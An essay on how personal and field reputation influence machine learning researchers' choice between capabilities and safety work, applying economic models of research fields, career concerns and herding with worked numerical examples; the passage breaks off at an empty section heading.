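# How Reputation Shapes Machine Learning Researchers' Choice Between Capabilities and Safety Work

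## The choice and the people who face it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It produced the large language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. People who work on these models do two broad kinds of research and engineering. Capabilities work is meant mainly to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Safety work is meant mainly to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model) and evaluating dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks.

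Many people choose between capabilities and safety work early in their careers. They include doctoral students looking for a supervisor and a thesis topic, recent graduates taking a first job, and engineers with a couple of years in industry deciding whether to apply to a research team. The last two groups overlap. The AI company Anthropic, advertising for a research engineer in alignment, describes the candidate as "both a scientist and an engineer". None of these people has much of a record yet, so one or two papers and the name of one employer may be most of what a stranger can learn about them. An established professor can spend two years on an odd topic without losing that standing, but a second-year student who does the same has little else to be judged on.

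### Four destinations

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors with their employers. The employers include universities (Berkeley, Tsinghua, Oxford), non-profit organisations such as the Center for AI Safety, government institutes in Britain, South Korea and Japan, and frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind). The list records who joined one international exchange, so it shows the range of employers but not how many jobs each kind offers.

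A university offers researchers autonomy and rewards them for published work with their names on it, but it pays badly and is short of computing power. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI. Transformer put the cost of training a frontier model in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, on more than 100,000 specialised chips known as GPUs, which no computer science department can afford.

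Frontier laboratories have the chips, money and models, but researchers who work there give up control over what gets published. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who closely reviewed papers before release, mostly for how they would look, and said that colleagues avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must be in industry to work on the best models, but that some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

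Non-profit safety organisations such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research promise speed and something like academic freedom without commercial pressure, but they depend on donors. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, by Transformer's count (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder). Because so much of the money comes from a small, close-knit group of donors, a researcher at a non-profit has good reason to care what those donors think.

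Much less is on record about what government institutes reward. Casper and colleagues call for tests of dangerous abilities, agreed risk thresholds and secure arrangements for outside evaluators. Officials need all of these, so an institute presumably values findings a regulator can act on more than novelty. Taking a job at an institute need not rule out working at the other three destinations. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to a non-profit he founded, and then became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

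Choosing an employer is a separate decision from choosing a topic. Universities and frontier laboratories both employ people in capabilities and safety work, so a move from a university to OpenAI does not by itself show whether someone has left safety work or taken it up.

### Where the line blurs

Both definitions depend on the purpose of the research, which is hard to judge from outside. Casper and colleagues define safety work in much the same way, as research on "making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The scope of safety work has also broadened. The government-backed *International AI Safety Report* covers malicious use, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) contrasts this broad sense of safety with an older one that centred on the long-term control of human-level AI. Research on AI ethics remains largely separate. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety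 and Ethics Research* (2025) reports, from a network analysis of over 6,000 papers, that safety and ethics researchers connect mostly with others in their own field.

The boundary between safety and capabilities work is harder to draw, and the standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two outputs from a model, and developers train a second model on those picks to predict which outputs a person would prefer. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

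Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used about an hour of human judgement to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They presented the method partly as a step towards aligning the objectives of AI systems with human values. Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied it to GPT-3, the company's large language model, and the result was both more honest and a much better product. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that human raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two were the same size, raters preferred the trained version about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, the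 trained version made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the original.

People in the safety community still argue about whether work on human feedback was "really" safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says it was, because later safety techniques would have been impossible without it and because developers will invest more in safety if safety work also makes models more valuable. It sorts the company's research into three classes, where most people use two. Capabilities research makes systems better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways of training systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work and how far they will hold for stronger systems. The argument is about the second class, which includes human feedback.

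In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) say that no clear boundary separates safety from capabilities research. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category was better use of human feedback, with 31 papers, compared with 19 on interpretability. They name three commercial incentives for doing safety research, which are its usefulness to the company's products, the company's reputation, and regulation.

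In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability. They combined 26 chat models' results on a dozen ability tests into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely each safety test tracked that score. MT-Bench, which rates conversation by standards meant to match human preference, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability, compared with an average of 67.5% for the ability tests themselves. MT-Bench was therefore as much a test of capability as the ability tests were, and a laboratory could raise its "alignment" result by training a bigger model. This shows that a paper's label is weak evidence of whether the work is safety or capabilities research, although the models are now old and a correlation across models cannot show that any particular technique is useless for safety.

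Researchers also disagree about how worrying this overlap is. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that come as a side effect of safety research. They advise safety researchers to measure those gains and keep them small, since plenty of other people are already advancing capabilities. They also note that pretraining, which makes models more accurate, improves several measures of robustness, so capabilities work can also help safety. Anthropic holds that many serious safety problems may only arise, and some safety methods only work, in very large models. That view makes it easier than Hendrycks and Mazeika's does to regard years spent building large models as preparation for safety work, or as part of it.

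Testing for dangerous abilities raises a similar problem. Evaluators have to draw out the most dangerous things a model can do, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Evaluators may therefore be unable to publish their best work.

### Two kinds of reputation

Machine learning researchers build their reputations in several ways, traditionally by publishing at large conferences such as NeurIPS or ICML and being cited by other researchers. Conference papers now matter less because conferences are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, so researchers post preprints, which are papers released before peer review, and the important ones have usually circulated on social media before the conference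 opens. Adam Gleave, founder of the non-profit FAR.AI, said this weakens the incentive to publish at conferences if a researcher's standing depends on "how many Twitter likes you get".

Known collaborators matter as well. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger has to be checked from scratch and that taking someone he already knows is "just so much easier". An engineer can also point to a widely used system they helped to train, though the credit is hard to divide. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues, for example, has twenty authors and marks nine of them as primary. Anthropic stated in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up capabilities progress. A capabilities researcher there would have to rely on the products and on what colleagues say, while an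 interpretability researcher could build an ordinary list of publications.

All of this shapes personal reputation, which is what employers and peers believe about one researcher's ability. Field reputation is how promising or respectable the wider profession considers a research area. Everyone in the area shares it, and it can rise or fall without any of them getting better or worse at their jobs. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors in safety research, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and the number of safety papers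 has also grown.

The two reputations affect each other. Someone who thinks a field is foolish may conclude that the people who chose it are foolish too. Krueger has written that some claims on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, lead established academics to think this of its users. Reputation also depends on who is judging. Membership of the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to earn it. Some researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies language by computer, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. A young researcher can be well known in one of these circles and unknown, or mildly disliked, in the other.

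### Entering, staying and moving back

Discussions of careers in safety tend to conflate three questions: why people enter the work, why they stay, and whether they later move back. Moving back means returning to mainstream work after a period in a niche, a research area with few workers and little standing in the wider field at the time. A student might enter because she is worried about AI, stay because her papers and friends are all in safety, and move back six years later because a laboratory doubles her pay. A survey of people now in safety work can provide evidence about why she entered and stayed, but not about why she moved back, because she would no longer be in the sample. Low standing at the start also doesn't determine whether she will leave, since she may get used to it or the field may become fashionable.

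Moves back to capabilities work are also hard to count, because the line between it and safety work is blurred. An alignment researcher at a laboratory who spends more and more time making the company's chatbot pleasant to use may cross into capabilities work without changing her job title. Employers can also move people. Google DeepMind has announced that it is partly pulling back from one kind of interpretability research, and the researchers affected did not necessarily choose to change topic.

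Researchers have at least four motives besides reputation. Two of them, pay and computing power, are difficult to separate from reputation because the frontier laboratories offer more of both and also carry prestige. A graduate who joins one could not easily say which of the three decided it. A third motive, interest in the problem, also comes mixed with others, as Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe suggested in a half-joking account of why people take up interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

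The fourth is concern about risk, which can work directly against reputation. Choosing a project partly for the standing it will bring later is a reputation investment, and it is worthwhile only if there is time to benefit. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years might conclude, "We can't be standing around writing." On that forecast, a conference paper is a poor use of three months, even if it would help its author's career in 2035. A colleague who shares all of that person's values but expects the same thing in thirty years can reasonably write the paper.

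## Models in which researchers bet on a field's reputation

A student who picks a research area bets part of her career on what other people will later think of that area. Economists and philosophers have modelled this bet for science in general. The model in *Research Waves* (Baccara, Levy and Razin, 2024) is the easiest to compare with the choice between capabilities and safety work. In it, equally able researchers choose between two fields, and their careers differ only because the fields' reputations differ. In models of personal ability, by contrast, employers try to work out which researchers are good.

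### What joining a field is worth

Each of two fields, A and B, is either viable or a dead end, and at the start nobody knows which. The profession assigns each field a probability p of being viable, which is somewhat higher for A than for B. A researcher who has joined a field receives p × v a year, where v is the yearly reward for working in a field known to be viable. This reward represents salary, promotion chances and the like, and it rises and falls with p throughout her career. A researcher who has joined neither field receives nothing, which represents working on a low-risk topic with little reward. Nobody can leave a field after joining it.

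On the day she joins, her expected payoff is p·v/r, where r is the yearly rate at which she discounts the future. With v at 1 and r at 10%, a field with a belief of 0.6 is worth 6 and a field with a belief of 0.4 is worth 4. Her income depends on the field's future reputation, but the formula needs only today's because a rational belief already includes any change the profession expects. If the profession expected, on balance, to think better of the field next year, it would think better of it now. Anyone who joins therefore picks the field with the higher belief at that moment. Deciding when to join is harder, because waiting costs income but gives time for news to arrive.

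News about a field comes at random, at a rate λ that rises with the number of researchers in it. Baccara and colleagues treat two kinds of news separately. In the bad-news setting only failures are visible, as when a drug in trials turns out to have severe side effects. One failure proves the field a dead end, and each quiet month makes viability a little more likely:

dp/dt = +λp(1−p)

In the good-news setting only breakthroughs are visible. One breakthrough proves the field viable, and each quiet month counts against it:

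dp/dt = −λp(1−p)

Either way, the belief changes fastest when the profession is most unsure and hardly changes when it is nearly certain. The odds, p/(1−p), are easier to work with. Over t years of silence, they grow by a factor of e^(λt) in the bad-news setting and shrink by the same factor in the good-news setting.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the profession starts with a belief of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, and that news arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year in A and 0.1 in B. As long as no news comes, the beliefs move like this:

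| Years of silence | Good news only: A | Good news only: B | Bad news only: A | Bad news only: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | over 0.99 | 0.64 |

With good news only, belief in A falls to the same level as belief in B after ln(2.25)/0.4, or about 2.0 years, when both stand at 0.35. The 2.25 is the ratio of the starting odds, and the 0.4 is the difference between the two news rates. Belief in A falls faster because more people are looking for a breakthrough there, so their failure to find one is stronger evidence against A. With bad news only, the same scrutiny helps A, and the gap widens from 0.20 to about 0.42 after five years. The gap later narrows as both beliefs approach 1, but belief in B always stays below belief in A.

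### One bandwagon or two surges

The news rates in that example were fixed, but in the full model they depend on how many people join, which leads to very different outcomes in the two settings.

In the bad-news setting, the first people to join choose A. Because of their work, the absence of failures there is more reassuring, so A's reputation rises faster than B's and joining A becomes even more attractive to everyone else. Researchers enter B only if bad news about A arrives before they have all committed. Baccara and colleagues call this a bandwagon. It differs from herding because these researchers all see the same news and hold the same beliefs, so they have no private evidence to go against.

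What stops everyone from joining A on the first day is the chance to let others test it. A researcher gains from waiting as long as

λ_A(1−p_A) × p_B·v/r > p_A·v

The left side is the chance of bad news about A over the coming year, multiplied by the value of joining B instead. The right side is the income from A that she gives up. In the example, with r at 10%, B is worth 4 and a year in A brings 0.6, so the two sides are equal when the chance of bad news is 0.15 a year, which corresponds to a news rate of 0.375 for A. A group large enough to raise the rate to that level joins A at once, and the rest follow at an increasing pace. More patient researchers would hold off at first. If news reaches a field that nobody new has joined at a rate of 0.1, these are researchers with a discount rate below about 2.7%.

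In the good-news setting, the first researchers to join also choose A. If no breakthrough comes, A's reputation falls faster than B's because more people are working on A, and B eventually takes the lead. Some researchers foresee this and wait. The first group grows until joining A now is as attractive as waiting for a chance to join B. Some time after B's reputation overtakes A's, a second surge of researchers joins B, and others follow more gradually.

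For the illustrative numbers, again with r at 10% and a background news rate of 0.1, the first group raises A's news rate to about 0.49. The surge into B comes after about six years without news, long after B has taken the lead. By then the belief in A has dropped to about 0.08 and the belief in B to 0.27. B's reputation is a third lower than when the people entering it started waiting, but it has fallen less than A's. On the starting beliefs, the probability of six years without news is about 35%.

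If the profession is small, everyone joins the first group, so there is no second surge and B stays empty. B never grows larger than A unless good news arrives. If laboratories need a critical mass of staff before they produce anything, more people join A before its news rate is high enough to make waiting worthwhile, so fewer are left for B. If researchers are very patient (a discount rate below about 3.2% in the example), they all wait for news and nobody joins either field.

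Baccara and colleagues give two real cases in which good news resolved doubts about a field. The first is mRNA vaccines, which date from the late 1980s. Many scientists had come to regard the idea as too unreliable before it succeeded in the Covid-19 pandemic. The second is neural networks, the technique underlying today's language models. They quote a Guardian column that praises Geoffrey Hinton, a recent Nobel laureate in physics, for his "dogged persistence" in believing in neural networks after his discipline had discredited them.

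The history of neural networks fits the good-news rule, since years of disappointment ended in an indisputable success. Hinton is a poor match for the researchers in the model, who always join the field with the better reputation. The people most like him appear in a footnote, as a possible source of the background news rate. They are so strongly inclined towards a field that they specialise in it from the start. Hinton was also chosen as an example after his field had succeeded, and someone equally determined in a field that never revived would not have been the subject of a newspaper column.

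### Citations, tenure clocks and grants

Baccara and colleagues then add three features of academic life, beginning with citations. Whoever enters a field first receives a permanent bonus on her yearly income, because later papers will cite hers. A large bonus discourages researchers from entering B, even though B's bonus is still available after others have claimed the one in A. Anyone planning to be first into B now loses more by waiting, so if she enters B at all, she should do so immediately, when A offers the same bonus and a better reputation. In the bad-news setting, everyone enters A together. In the good-news setting, they either all enter A together or all wait for news, and researchers no longer split between the fields.

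That result depends on the assumption that the bonus goes only to the very first entrants and does not shrink when many people share it. The authors note that crowding could lead people to enter both fields at the same time. They also sketch a version in which a researcher gains citations from everyone who joins her field after her. In that version, the bandwagon in the bad-news setting can form in B if people expect it to, provided that B starts close enough behind A.

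The model treats a tenure clock, the fixed period after which a university promotes or dismisses a junior academic, as a deadline for choosing a field. With bad news only, the deadline pushes any researchers still waiting into A. With good news only, it forces very patient researchers, who would otherwise have waited forever, to choose, and some may end up in B. For less patient researchers, who would have split between the fields without a deadline, one that falls before the surge into B makes a split less likely because it leaves B less time to overtake A.

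The shorter the deadline, the more the first group has to raise A's news rate before anyone is willing to hold out for B. In the example, a four-year deadline means raising it to about 0.52 instead of 0.49, and a one-year deadline means raising it to about 1.1. Reaching 1.1 may take more people than the profession has.

A grant to a field multiplies the income of everyone in it. With bad news only, a small grant to B slows the bandwagon into A, and a large enough one moves the whole bandwagon to B, but no grant gets researchers to work on both. In the example, a grant that raised incomes in B by half would make B as attractive as A, and a somewhat smaller one might be enough to move everyone to B. With good news only, a modest grant to B shrinks the first group that goes to A, which makes it more likely that B gets explored. A funder might want this because, as the paper notes, society can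 benefit from having several lines of research available before a crisis, and individual researchers have little reason to consider that benefit.

Baccara, Levy and Razin (2025) later revised the paper and kept the bandwagon and the two surges. The revision's abstract lists first-mover advantages, congestion and deadlines but not grants, so this section relies on the December 2024 version for the results on grants.

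### Whether credit spreads researchers out

Philosophers of science approached the same problem by asking what is best for the research community. The forum essay *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* recounts Philip Kitcher's example of a theory A that the evidence slightly favours over its rival B. Each scientist would be right to believe A, but it would be a mistake for the whole community to work on it. The question is what could persuade some scientists to work on B.

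Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, argues that science already has a good way to allocate researchers in the priority rule, which gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He has proposed that the rule brings the distribution of scientists among research programmes close to the social optimum. A simple example shows how competition for credit could do this. Suppose that programme A has a 0.6 chance of success and B a 0.4 chance, however many people work on each, and everyone in a programme is equally likely to get the credit. Among 100 researchers, each one's expected credit is the same in both programmes when 60 work on A and 40 on B. Each additional researcher in A lowers the expected credit there, which gives newcomers a reason to consider B. Strevens then considers several possible causes of herding, by which he means that one programme has far more researchers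 than the optimum.

In Olszewski's *A theory of citations* (2018), a popular topic attracts researchers because more people will later cite work on it. Each researcher writes one paper, on topic X or topic Y, and may be better suited to one of them. Some are partisans, who write on the topic they do best. Others seek citations. A paper's citations equal its quality multiplied by the share of later researchers who work on the same topic. In one worked example, half of the researchers are citation-seekers and two-thirds of all researchers are better suited to X. It would be most efficient for only that two-thirds to write on X, but in equilibrium 75% of all researchers do, because a citation-seeker writes on Y only if she is at least three times better at it. Half of the citation-seekers who are better suited to Y therefore write on X.

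Two of Olszewski's points are relevant to machine learning. He assumes that the market cannot tell the topics apart, so it compares everyone's citation counts directly. If employers compared researchers only with others on the same topic, researchers would have less reason to switch. He also argues that the distortion is probably greater in disciplines where talent carries over between topics, because researchers who switch lose little quality. Someone who can train large models for a product team can often train them for a safety experiment too, which would make machine learning more prone to bunching than a discipline of narrow specialists.

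The best evidence on these effects comes from genetics. In *Academic Bubbles*, Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026) model researchers who can either search for new topics or work on an active one. Sometimes a bad signal arrives about an active topic, after which the topic is more likely to be worthless than important. Researchers who care only about the final value of the work drop it. Researchers with strong enough career concerns keep working on it, because papers on an active topic get cited whether or not the topic turns out to matter. Lowery and colleagues call this an academic bubble. They do not conclude that universities should stop rewarding citations, because paying researchers only for eventual success would expose them to a lot of risk and encourage them to leave the work to others. In some cases, nobody would do any research at all.

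They tested the model on 857,025 papers about human genes, published between 1980 and 2018. Genes are convenient topics because they have clear boundaries and their importance can be measured independently of their popularity, using studies that scan the whole genome for links to disease. Papers on less-studied genes received about 0.2 fewer citations a year than papers on more-studied genes of similar importance, compared with an average of 2.85 for all papers. They also controlled for the journal and year, the type of disease and the scientist in charge.

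Popular genes might still be better in ways that the genome-wide studies miss. A further test used the fact that genes with a counterpart in mice attract more research to isolate the effect of crowding, and it again showed a citation penalty for neglected genes. This estimate is much larger, at almost seven citations, but it has a wide margin of error, and a mouse counterpart might make papers more citable for other reasons, such as allowing better experiments. The test therefore supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

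Lowery and colleagues also found that senior scientists, and those employed directly by the US National Institutes of Health, worked on less crowded genes. They found weaker evidence that scientists outside the top ten universities did the same. These findings match their prediction that people with less to gain from career rewards are less likely to choose crowded topics. If the prediction holds for machine learning, doctoral students and recent graduates should be the most drawn to topics that are already popular.

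The models differ mainly in how the other people in a field affect a researcher's choice to join it. In the priority race, researchers compete for a fixed amount of credit, so they have reason to avoid a crowded field. Crowding makes a field more attractive in Olszewski's model, where the other researchers are an audience. Baccara and colleagues' basic model has neither effect, and other researchers matter only because their work produces news. The models also reward different kinds of priority. Strevens considers a reward for making a discovery first, which can send researchers to a neglected programme. Baccara and colleagues consider a reward for entering a field first, which sends all researchers to the favourite if it is large.

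The genetics results support the audience effect, at least for citations per paper. They do not show whether a researcher who publishes on a neglected gene is more likely to become the leading expert on it, which might matter more to an employer than a small difference in citations. Researchers can also crowd into similar work for reasons other than credit. *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) shows that scientists who choose the projects with the highest expected value can end up making slight variations on existing work when new lines of research would be worth more in the long run. In Mandler's model, pursuing citations sometimes reduces this problem and sometimes does not.

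### Capabilities as field A, safety as field B

Baccara and colleagues do not apply their model to AI safety, so reading A as capabilities work and B as safety work is an interpretation. Some of it fits well. Safety was for years a small field that most academics dismissed, and the model offers a reason why such a reputation can last without anyone having shown that the field is worthless. Few people worked on safety, so little new information came out that could change anyone's mind.

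The model fits less well with how safety gained ground. In the good-news setting, B attracts people because A has disappointed them, and a breakthrough in A sends everyone who is still undecided into A. But safety, judging by the growth in MATS applications, became popular while capabilities work was highly successful. Disappointment with capabilities does not easily explain that growth. The growth does not refute the model, though, because capabilities work may have gained far more people over the same period.

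A better explanation is that the two fields' prospects are linked, whereas the model treats them as independent. More capable systems can do more harm, so a breakthrough in capabilities makes safety work look more worthwhile. Such systems also give safety researchers something to study. Baccara and colleagues briefly consider fields whose viability is positively correlated, as it might be when one field splits into several. They expect this to make B less likely to attract anyone in the good-news setting, because A's failures would also make B look less viable. For AI, the correlation could also be negative, since a serious accident might damage the reputation of capabilities work and improve that of safety work. A model of this choice would need both kinds of link, and it is not obvious which would be stronger.

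A version of the model for machine learning would also need to treat pay differently. In *Research Waves*, a field's reputation determines salary, among other things, and a proven field pays the same whether it is A or B. Frontier laboratories pay well because they expect to sell what their researchers build, whatever other scientists think of the work. The grant multiplier can represent this. A pay premium for capabilities work would act like a grant to A and draw in a larger first group, and donors' money for safety would act like a grant to B. On this reading, whether donors can get people to work on both depends on the kind of news the profession sees. Modest funding helps if only breakthroughs are visible, but if only failures are visible, funding does nothing until it is large enough to move everyone.

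Moral motives are also missing, apart from a remark that researchers who prefer one field would be more likely to explore it. One could add a yearly benefit w that a researcher worried about AI risk gets from doing safety work, whatever its reputation. With beliefs of 0.6 for capabilities and 0.4 for safety, she would choose safety if w exceeded 0.2v, a fifth of the benefit of a place in a proven field. People like her would enter first and produce the early results on which everyone else's opinion of the field depends, so reputation would explain the choices of later entrants better than those of the first.

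Leaving out this motive also gives the wrong answer for people who expect powerful AI soon. In the model, a short horizon acts like a high discount rate, so these researchers go straight to the field with the better reputation rather than wait. But a researcher who expects powerful AI soon and fears what it will do may move into safety work at once.

The assumption that nobody can leave a field matters most when asking whether researchers would move back. Baccara and colleagues assume an infinite switching cost because it keeps the mathematics manageable. In the good-news example, the researchers in A see their field's reputation fall from 0.6 to 0.08 and stay where they are, although B would by then offer them more than three times the payoff. With a moderate switching cost, many of them would leave. The first choice would also matter less, because a mistake would be easier to correct, and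 people would have less reason to wait before choosing. Capabilities and safety researchers share many methods, and work on human feedback counts as either, so the cost of moving between them is probably well short of infinite. What scientists lose when they change topic can be measured, but the model cannot predict who will switch because it rules switching out.

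## Models in which researchers protect their own reputation

In *Research Waves*, a researcher who picks a dead end loses income, but nobody thinks less of her judgement. Real employers do judge people by the bets they made, which gives people an incentive to act in ways that will make future employers think they have high ability. Economists call this incentive career concerns. The models in this section describe managers and investors, so applying them to capabilities and safety researchers is again an interpretation.

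### How employers learn about ability

The standard model comes from Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). A manager's yearly output is the sum of her talent, her effort and luck, and employers see only the total. At the start, neither she nor her employers know her talent. Employers pay her what they expect her to produce, so working harder this year raises her later pay by raising her output and making her look more talented. Holmström compares her position to a rat race. Employers know how much effort to expect and allow for it, so she doesn't fool them, but if she worked less she would look less talented than she is.

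Each new result counts for less as her record grows. If employers' first estimate is about as reliable as one year's output, the first year's output gets a weight of 1/2 in their revised estimate, the second year's 1/3 and the tenth year's 1/11. The incentive to impress is therefore strongest at the start of a career, but it never fades completely if talent changes over time. In Holmström's equations, if the yearly change in talent has a tenth of the variance of luck, the weight on the latest year's output eventually settles at about 27%. Machine learning may resemble this case, since someone who was good at the methods of 2015 is not necessarily good at training large language models. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in this part of the model and found that the results stayed qualitatively the same.

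Holmström then turns to the choice of projects, which is closer to the choice of a research area. An illustrative example helps here. Suppose that half of all researchers are able, that an able researcher's bet on a topic succeeds 80% of the time, and that anyone else's succeeds half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a researcher is able becomes

- after a success: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.62
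- after a failure: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.29

Successes happen 65% of the time, so her average reputation after the bet is 0.5, the same as before. A researcher who cares only about that average has no reason to avoid the bet, but one who dislikes risk would rather do work that reveals nothing about her. Holmström's risk-averse manager would claim to have found no worthwhile projects, and if she had to invest, she would prefer a project whose failure she could blame on outside causes.

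This doesn't clearly make a niche the riskier choice. A capabilities researcher can often find out within months whether a new training method works. But it may stay unclear for years whether an alignment method would control a much more powerful system, and a researcher who doubts her own ability might find that uncertainty comfortable.

The manager becomes more cautious still when she alone can tell how promising a project is. In Holmström's second example, an untalented manager's project succeeds half the time, while a talented manager's succeeds with a probability that only the manager knows. Employers assume that she invests whenever that probability is above 0.5. If they initially think there is a 0.5 chance that she is talented, a success raises her reputation to 0.6 and a failure lowers it to 0.33. A project with a probability just above 0.5 would leave her reputation at 0.47 on average,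 so she does better by declining it and staying at 0.5. She would invest only if the probability was above 0.75. Once employers realise this, they expect more of any project she proposes, so a failure damages her reputation more and her threshold rises again. In the only equilibrium, she never invests, even though she is not averse to risk.

A student faces a milder version of this if they want to work on an unfashionable safety problem that their supervisor cannot assess. Holmström adds that the result could reverse for a manager who knows that employers undervalue her, because she could prove herself by taking a risk.

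### Being wrong in company

Herding means choosing what others choose, even against one's own evidence. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argue that managers who worry about their reputations sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. This is bad for society but can be rational for the manager, because able people tend to receive similar evidence, so a mistake hurts a manager's reputation less when others make it too.

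The earlier example can be extended to show this. Half of researchers are able, and able ones judge a field correctly 80% of the time, but now their judgements always coincide. The others are right half the time, independently of everyone else. Two researchers each judge whether a field is viable and follow their own judgement, and the truth later comes out. The four combinations of ability are equally likely, and each one gives the following chances:

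| Who is able | Second researcher wrong alone | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.20 |
| Only the first | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Only the second | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The probability that the second researcher is able is the sum of the rows in which she is able, divided by the total. It is 0.10/0.75, or 0.13, if she alone was wrong, and (0.20 + 0.10)/0.65, or 0.46, if both were wrong. A lone mistake is strong evidence against the person who made it because two able researchers never disagree in this example. The probability is 0.53 if she alone was right and 0.65 if both were right.

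Suppose the first researcher has publicly dismissed a field and the second privately thinks it viable. Their evidence is equally good and points in opposite directions, so each has an even chance of being right. If the second researcher follows her own judgement, her expected reputation is the average of 0.53 and 0.13, which is 0.33. If she pretends to agree, it is the average of 0.65 and 0.46, or about 0.56. Observers will eventually realise that she always agrees and stop drawing conclusions from her agreement, which leaves her reputation at 0.5, still better than 0.33. She therefore copies the first researcher, and nobody else benefits from her evidence. A profession's low opinion of a field could rest on the judgement of the few people who spoke first.

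Researchers face pressure to agree even if observers never learn whether the field was viable. In that case, observers who believe that both researchers followed their own judgement rate someone who agreed with her colleague at 0.60 and someone who disagreed at 0.33. This is relevant to any field whose worth takes decades to establish.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that people can herd even when able people make their mistakes independently. Scharfstein and Stein had believed that herding required able people to make similar mistakes, but this is true only in special cases, such as when the field is equally likely to be viable or not at the outset. Suppose the field starts with a 60% chance of being viable and able researchers make their mistakes independently. Being right then earns a reputation of 0.62 and being wrong 0.29, whatever anyone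 else did. The first researcher joins the field, and the second has evidence against it that cancels out the first's evidence, so the chance is 60% again. Joining gives the second researcher an expected reputation of 0.48, compared with 0.42 for staying out, so she joins. She would do so even if a dead end would cost her funder far more than a viable field would bring in, because her reputation depends on whether she is right, not on how much is at stake. If enough researchers decide in turn, this kind of herding is certain to start.

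In the models so far, researchers know no more about their own ability than observers do. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, found that managers with no such private knowledge herd, but that managers who know enough about their own ability "anti-herd", contradicting others more often than is efficient. Ottaviani and Sørensen calculated how much self-knowledge this takes. In the example with coinciding judgements, herding stops once a researcher with promising private signs about her ability thinks she is more than two-thirds likely to be able. Contradicting a colleague is then a sign of confidence, and some researchers with less promising signs do it too, to appear confident.

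Extending that calculation to two people with different reputations shows that a researcher needs much stronger private evidence to contradict someone with a better reputation. If observers think the other person is able with probability 0.5, the researcher's evidence must double the odds that she is able herself. If that probability is 0.9, her evidence must multiply the odds by ten. When most academics dismissed alignment, a student who entered the field was contradicting the people with the best reputations in her profession.

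The direction of the pressure depends on whose opinion matters to the researcher. A student who hopes to work at a safety non-profit may find that capabilities work is the unpopular choice. Within safety work, she might copy the research agenda of a famous mentor whose approach she privately doubts. Herding can therefore keep people out of a niche until it has respected members, and then draw them in.

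### Overstating early, standing firm later

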